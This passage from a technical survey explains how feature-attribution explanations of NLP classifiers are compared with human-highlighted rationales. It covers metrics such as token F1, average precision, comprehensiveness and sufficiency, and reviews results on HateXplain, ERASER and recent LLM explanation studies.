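For HateXplain, three annotators labelled each post, and two or three of them highlighted the words that justified a label of "hateful" or "offensive". They marked about 5 of the 23 tokens in an average post. Mathew and colleagues averaged the marks, so words that more people chose count for more. A post is normal mostly because it contains no abuse, so normal posts have no highlights.

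Sometimes the label itself is in doubt, and highlights that justify a wrong label are poor ground truth. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), the model disagreed with the label on 597 of the 1,922 HateXplain posts in a test sample. Two researchers reviewed those 597 posts and judged 335 to be problematic, including posts labeled "normal" that insulted a group. They reviewed only disagreements, so this doesn't give the error rate for the whole dataset. Expert annotators may do better. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports agreement of 0.62 on the highlights in HateBRXplain, a set of Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts annotated.

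Most of these datasets are in English. *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds word-level marks for hate speech in Hindi and Telugu, and *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists earlier collections in Vietnamese, Persian and other languages.

### Comparing highlights with the marks, or querying the model

Let $H$ be the set of words that the annotator marked and $E$ the set that the attribution method highlights. **Token F1** combines the precision $P$ and recall $R$ of the highlighted words:

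$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|E \cap H|}{|E| + |H|}$$

**Overlap F1**, or IOU F1, compares unbroken stretches of text, called spans. The overlap between two spans is the number of words they share divided by the number of words in at least one of them. A highlighted span counts as a match if its overlap with a marked span is more than one half. Overlap F1 then applies the F1 formula to spans instead of words.

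The **area under the precision-recall curve** uses the full ranking, so there is no need to choose how many words to highlight. It measures how precision changes as the method highlights more words and recall rises. A common way to estimate it is average precision, which takes the precision at the rank of each marked word:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{j \in H} P@\mathrm{rank}(j)$$

**Comprehensiveness** and **sufficiency**, the deletion tests from an earlier section, don't use the annotator's marks. If $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text $x$, then

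$$\mathrm{comp} = p(x) - p(x \setminus E), \qquad \mathrm{suff} = p(x) - p(E)$$

Here $x \setminus E$ is the text without the highlighted words, and $p(E)$ is the model's probability given only those words. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. For methods that score every token, ERASER averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

Take the sentence from the first section, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and suppose that the annotator marked "acting is superb". A method ranks the words as follows, with the remaining three below them:

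| Rank | Word | Marked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | Yes |
| 2 | but | No |
| 3 | acting | Yes |
| 4 | is (first) | No |
| 5 | the (second) | No |
| 6 | is (second) | Yes |

If the method highlights its top three words, precision and recall are both two thirds, so token F1 is 0.67. Overlap F1 is zero because the three words aren't next to each other, so each is a separate span and none covers more than a third of "acting is superb". Average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72.

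Suppose the model gives the full sentence a 0.90 probability of being positive. Without the three highlighted words, the probability falls to 0.20, so comprehensiveness is 0.70. With only "but acting superb", the probability is 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. Another model might also give the full sentence 0.90 but still give 0.88 without those words. Its comprehensiveness would be 0.02, but token F1 would still be 0.67.

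### Results from 2019 and 2020

DeYoung and colleagues tested attention weights, gradients and LIME on classifiers that combined an LSTM with BERT or, for the longest texts, with older word embeddings. The table compares attention and LIME with random scores.

| Dataset | Area: attention | Area: LIME | Area: random | Comp.: attention | Comp.: LIME | Comp.: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
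| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention matched the human marks better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had higher comprehensiveness on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can be plausible without being faithful. On CoS-E, LIME matched the marks less well than random scores did, yet deleting LIME's top words affected the model's prediction about three times as much as deleting the top words under random scores.

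Attention's two largest leads may be artifacts of the metric. If a method gives every word the same score, its precision-recall curve has only two points. Joining them with a straight line gives an area of $(1+q)/2$, where $q$ is the share of words that annotators marked. That area would be about 0.51 for Evidence Inference and 0.54 for BoolQ, close to the reported 0.506 and 0.525. The attention weights on those datasets may have been nearly uniform, which would also explain why deleting the top words had almost no effect.

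Atanasova and colleagues used e-SNLI, film reviews and a set of tweets marked for sentiment. They trained five copies each of a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The table shows average precision for BERT.

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.710 |
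| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

The scores for tweets are high partly because annotators marked about half the words, so even random attributions reached 0.573. The mean of the gradient did well, which is surprising because it found few of the planted tokens in the tests by Bastings and colleagues. The software may have taken absolute values before averaging, which would stop positive and negative slopes from cancelling.

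The two studies' results differ on which methods are more faithful. On e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues measured a comprehensiveness of 0.437 for LIME and 0.180 for the gradient. Atanasova and colleagues replaced the top words with a mask token instead of deleting them, and performance fell faster with the gradient's ranking than with LIME's. The models and settings also differed, so the reversal has several possible causes.

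Atanasova and colleagues also computed attributions for networks with random weights. On e-SNLI, the gradient's average precision was 0.410 for an untrained LSTM and 0.502 for a trained one, compared with 0.297 for random scores. More than half of the trained LSTM's improvement over random scores was thus present before training. Random weights don't encode that "holds a stick" contradicts "empty-handed", so something simpler, such as the position of the words, probably accounts for it. But the attributions for an untrained BERT matched the annotators' marks no better than random scores did.

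### Reasons that no person would mark

A model can label an example correctly for reasons that no annotator would give. Suppose a model has learned that hypotheses with words such as "empty-handed" usually contradict the premise, and it does not use the premise at all. It still labels the example above correctly. A faithful attribution highlights only "empty-handed", so it includes just one of the four marked words, while a method that wrongly adds "holds a stick" gets a perfect score.

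Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided answers. Such answers reflect what people think the model should do, and an attribution has to explain the model's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. If the model predicts "entailment" when the correct label is "contradiction", the words annotators highlighted for "contradiction" don't tell us which words led to the prediction. Atanasova and colleagues avoid this mismatch by computing every attribution for the correct label, even if the model predicted another. But someone debugging the model usually wants to know why it made the wrong prediction.

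Highlights also don't show how words work together. "Holds a stick" and "empty-handed" contradict each other, but a rationale that is only a set of words doesn't record that connection. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, makes a similar point about fact-checking, where the evidence may be the match between a name in the claim and the same name in the source. Sun describes explanations that score pairs of words or spans, and a benchmark for them would need annotators to mark the connections too.

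Highlights that match human marks can still be useful even if the classifier relied on something else, provided that nobody presents them as the classifier's reasons. For example, a moderator deciding whether to remove a post may only need to find the abusive words quickly. Human marks can also come closer to showing what the model uses if researchers check that it relies on the marked words, or train it to do so.

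### Whether the marked words are enough for a model

Carton and colleagues ran such a check on six datasets, four of them from ERASER. They calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the annotators' marks. Their sufficiency score is 1 minus the fall in probability, ignoring any rise, so higher is better.

For RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, the average comprehensiveness of the marks ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, meaning that deleting the marked words lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of about 30 to 50 percentage points. This is good evidence that the model often used at least some of those words. But on five of the six datasets, the marks were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model.

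Two examples show why a human rationale can fail. In a FEVER example, the claim gives an album's release year, but the annotator left the album's title out of the rationale, which had a sufficiency of 0.005. In a comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator marked only one. The marked attack was enough for the prediction, but deleting it changed almost nothing because the other remained.

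Other failures come from the model. In an e-SNLI pair, a man "sits" on a couch in the premise and is "laying" on it in the hypothesis. The annotator marked those two words, which are enough for a person to label the pair, but their sufficiency for the model was 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's failure to learn the expected rule.

A model's default prediction can also distort the scores. If a model predicts "no attack" for an empty text, an empty rationale looks sufficient for every harmless comment. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the rationale with an empty text. Suppose the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.80 for the marked words and 0.60 for an empty text. The ordinary sufficiency is 0.90. The marked words account for 0.20 of the 0.30 difference between the full and empty texts, so the normalized sufficiency is only 0.67.

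They also measured the accuracy of models trained on full texts and models trained on the marked words alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one kind of model reading only the marked words was more accurate than a standard model reading the full text. By this measure, the rationales were good for FEVER, MultiRC and film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for short film-review passages and personal attacks.

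Some of the accuracy may come from which words were marked rather than from what they mean. The premise of a neutral e-SNLI pair has no marks, so a model trained only on marked words could recognize these pairs by the empty premise. Training on the marked words did improve accuracy significantly on e-SNLI, but this doesn't show that a model trained on full sentences relies on the same words.

Carton and colleagues then deleted random parts of each rationale. In the film reviews, sufficiency fell slowly, which suggests that many of the marked words are redundant. A model might need only one marked phrase out of ten, and a faithful attribution for it would have high precision but low recall. A benchmark based on these marks should therefore not require a method to find every mark, even if it includes only texts in which the marked words are necessary and sufficient for the prediction.

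### Training a model on the marks

ERASER includes some rationale models like those Zhou and colleagues tested on beer reviews. On e-SNLI, a selector trained on human marks reached a token F1 of 0.69, while one trained only on the labels reached 0.38. Their classification scores were almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.903, so training on the labels alone did little to steer the selector toward the words that people chose. Training on the marks makes the marks a better guide to which words the classifier could have used, although its prediction can still be unaffected by some of the selected words.

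Mathew and colleagues trained the attention weights of two models to resemble the human highlights in HateXplain. The table shows how closely the weights matched the highlights and what happened when the researchers deleted the five words with the most attention.

| Model | Trained on the marks? | Area under the precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | No | 0.643 | 0.278 |
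| Recurrent network | Yes | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| BERT | No | 0.778 | 0.447 |
| BERT | Yes | 0.626 | 0.424 |

Training made the recurrent network's attention much more like the human marks, but deleting its top words had about the same effect as before, so the model had not come to depend more on those words. BERT's attention matched the human marks less well after training. Mathew and colleagues trained only the attention in BERT's final layer, where, as with the LSTM for beer reviews, attention to a word does not necessarily mean that the model is using that word.

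### Marks and explanations for large language models

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) compare attributions for large language models with new human highlights. They removed up to 16 attention layers from five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to see whether LIME and KernelSHAP explanations changed. Four annotators each marked eight texts from each of eight datasets. Three of the eight texts were the same for all annotators, so each dataset has 23 different marked texts.

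The annotators' agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.66 on easy science questions, 0.39 and 0.33 on two sets of film reviews, and 0.29 on BoolQ. These estimates are rough because they use only three shared texts per dataset, but with agreement this low, we can't expect an attribution to match one person's marks much better than another person's marks do. Tropeano and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which often got worse as they removed layers from the model, even when its accuracy stayed the same.

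A large language model can also produce its own highlights when prompted to quote the words that decided its answer. Token F1 could measure how well these match human marks, but a high score would be weak evidence of faithfulness because the model has learned from human writing what people accept as a good reason. DeYoung and colleagues also published the marks for ERASER's test sets, so newer models may have seen them in training.

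In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) judge explanations without human marks. They gave three models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to the second question, with and without an explanation of that model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

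| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with the highest attribution | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Word or short span with the highest attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

A sentence's advantage over a word isn't surprising, since it contains more information, but it suggests that the sentence marks in FEVER and MultiRC may suit this kind of use better than single words. The gains from step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret because Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers, by an average of 18.2 points. Much of its value therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama.

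Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, instead compares DeepSeek-R1's explanations with the words that carry the most weight in a simple linear classifier. The texts include 25,000 film reviews and 7,458 news articles. When DeepSeek-R1's prediction was correct, its explanation included more of the words that supported the label and fewer of those that were evidence against it. But deleting the top supporting words from the news articles left the model's accuracy at 84.8%, compared with 85.4% after deleting random words. The explanations contain words that are good evidence for an article's topic, but the model could identify the topic almost as well without them.
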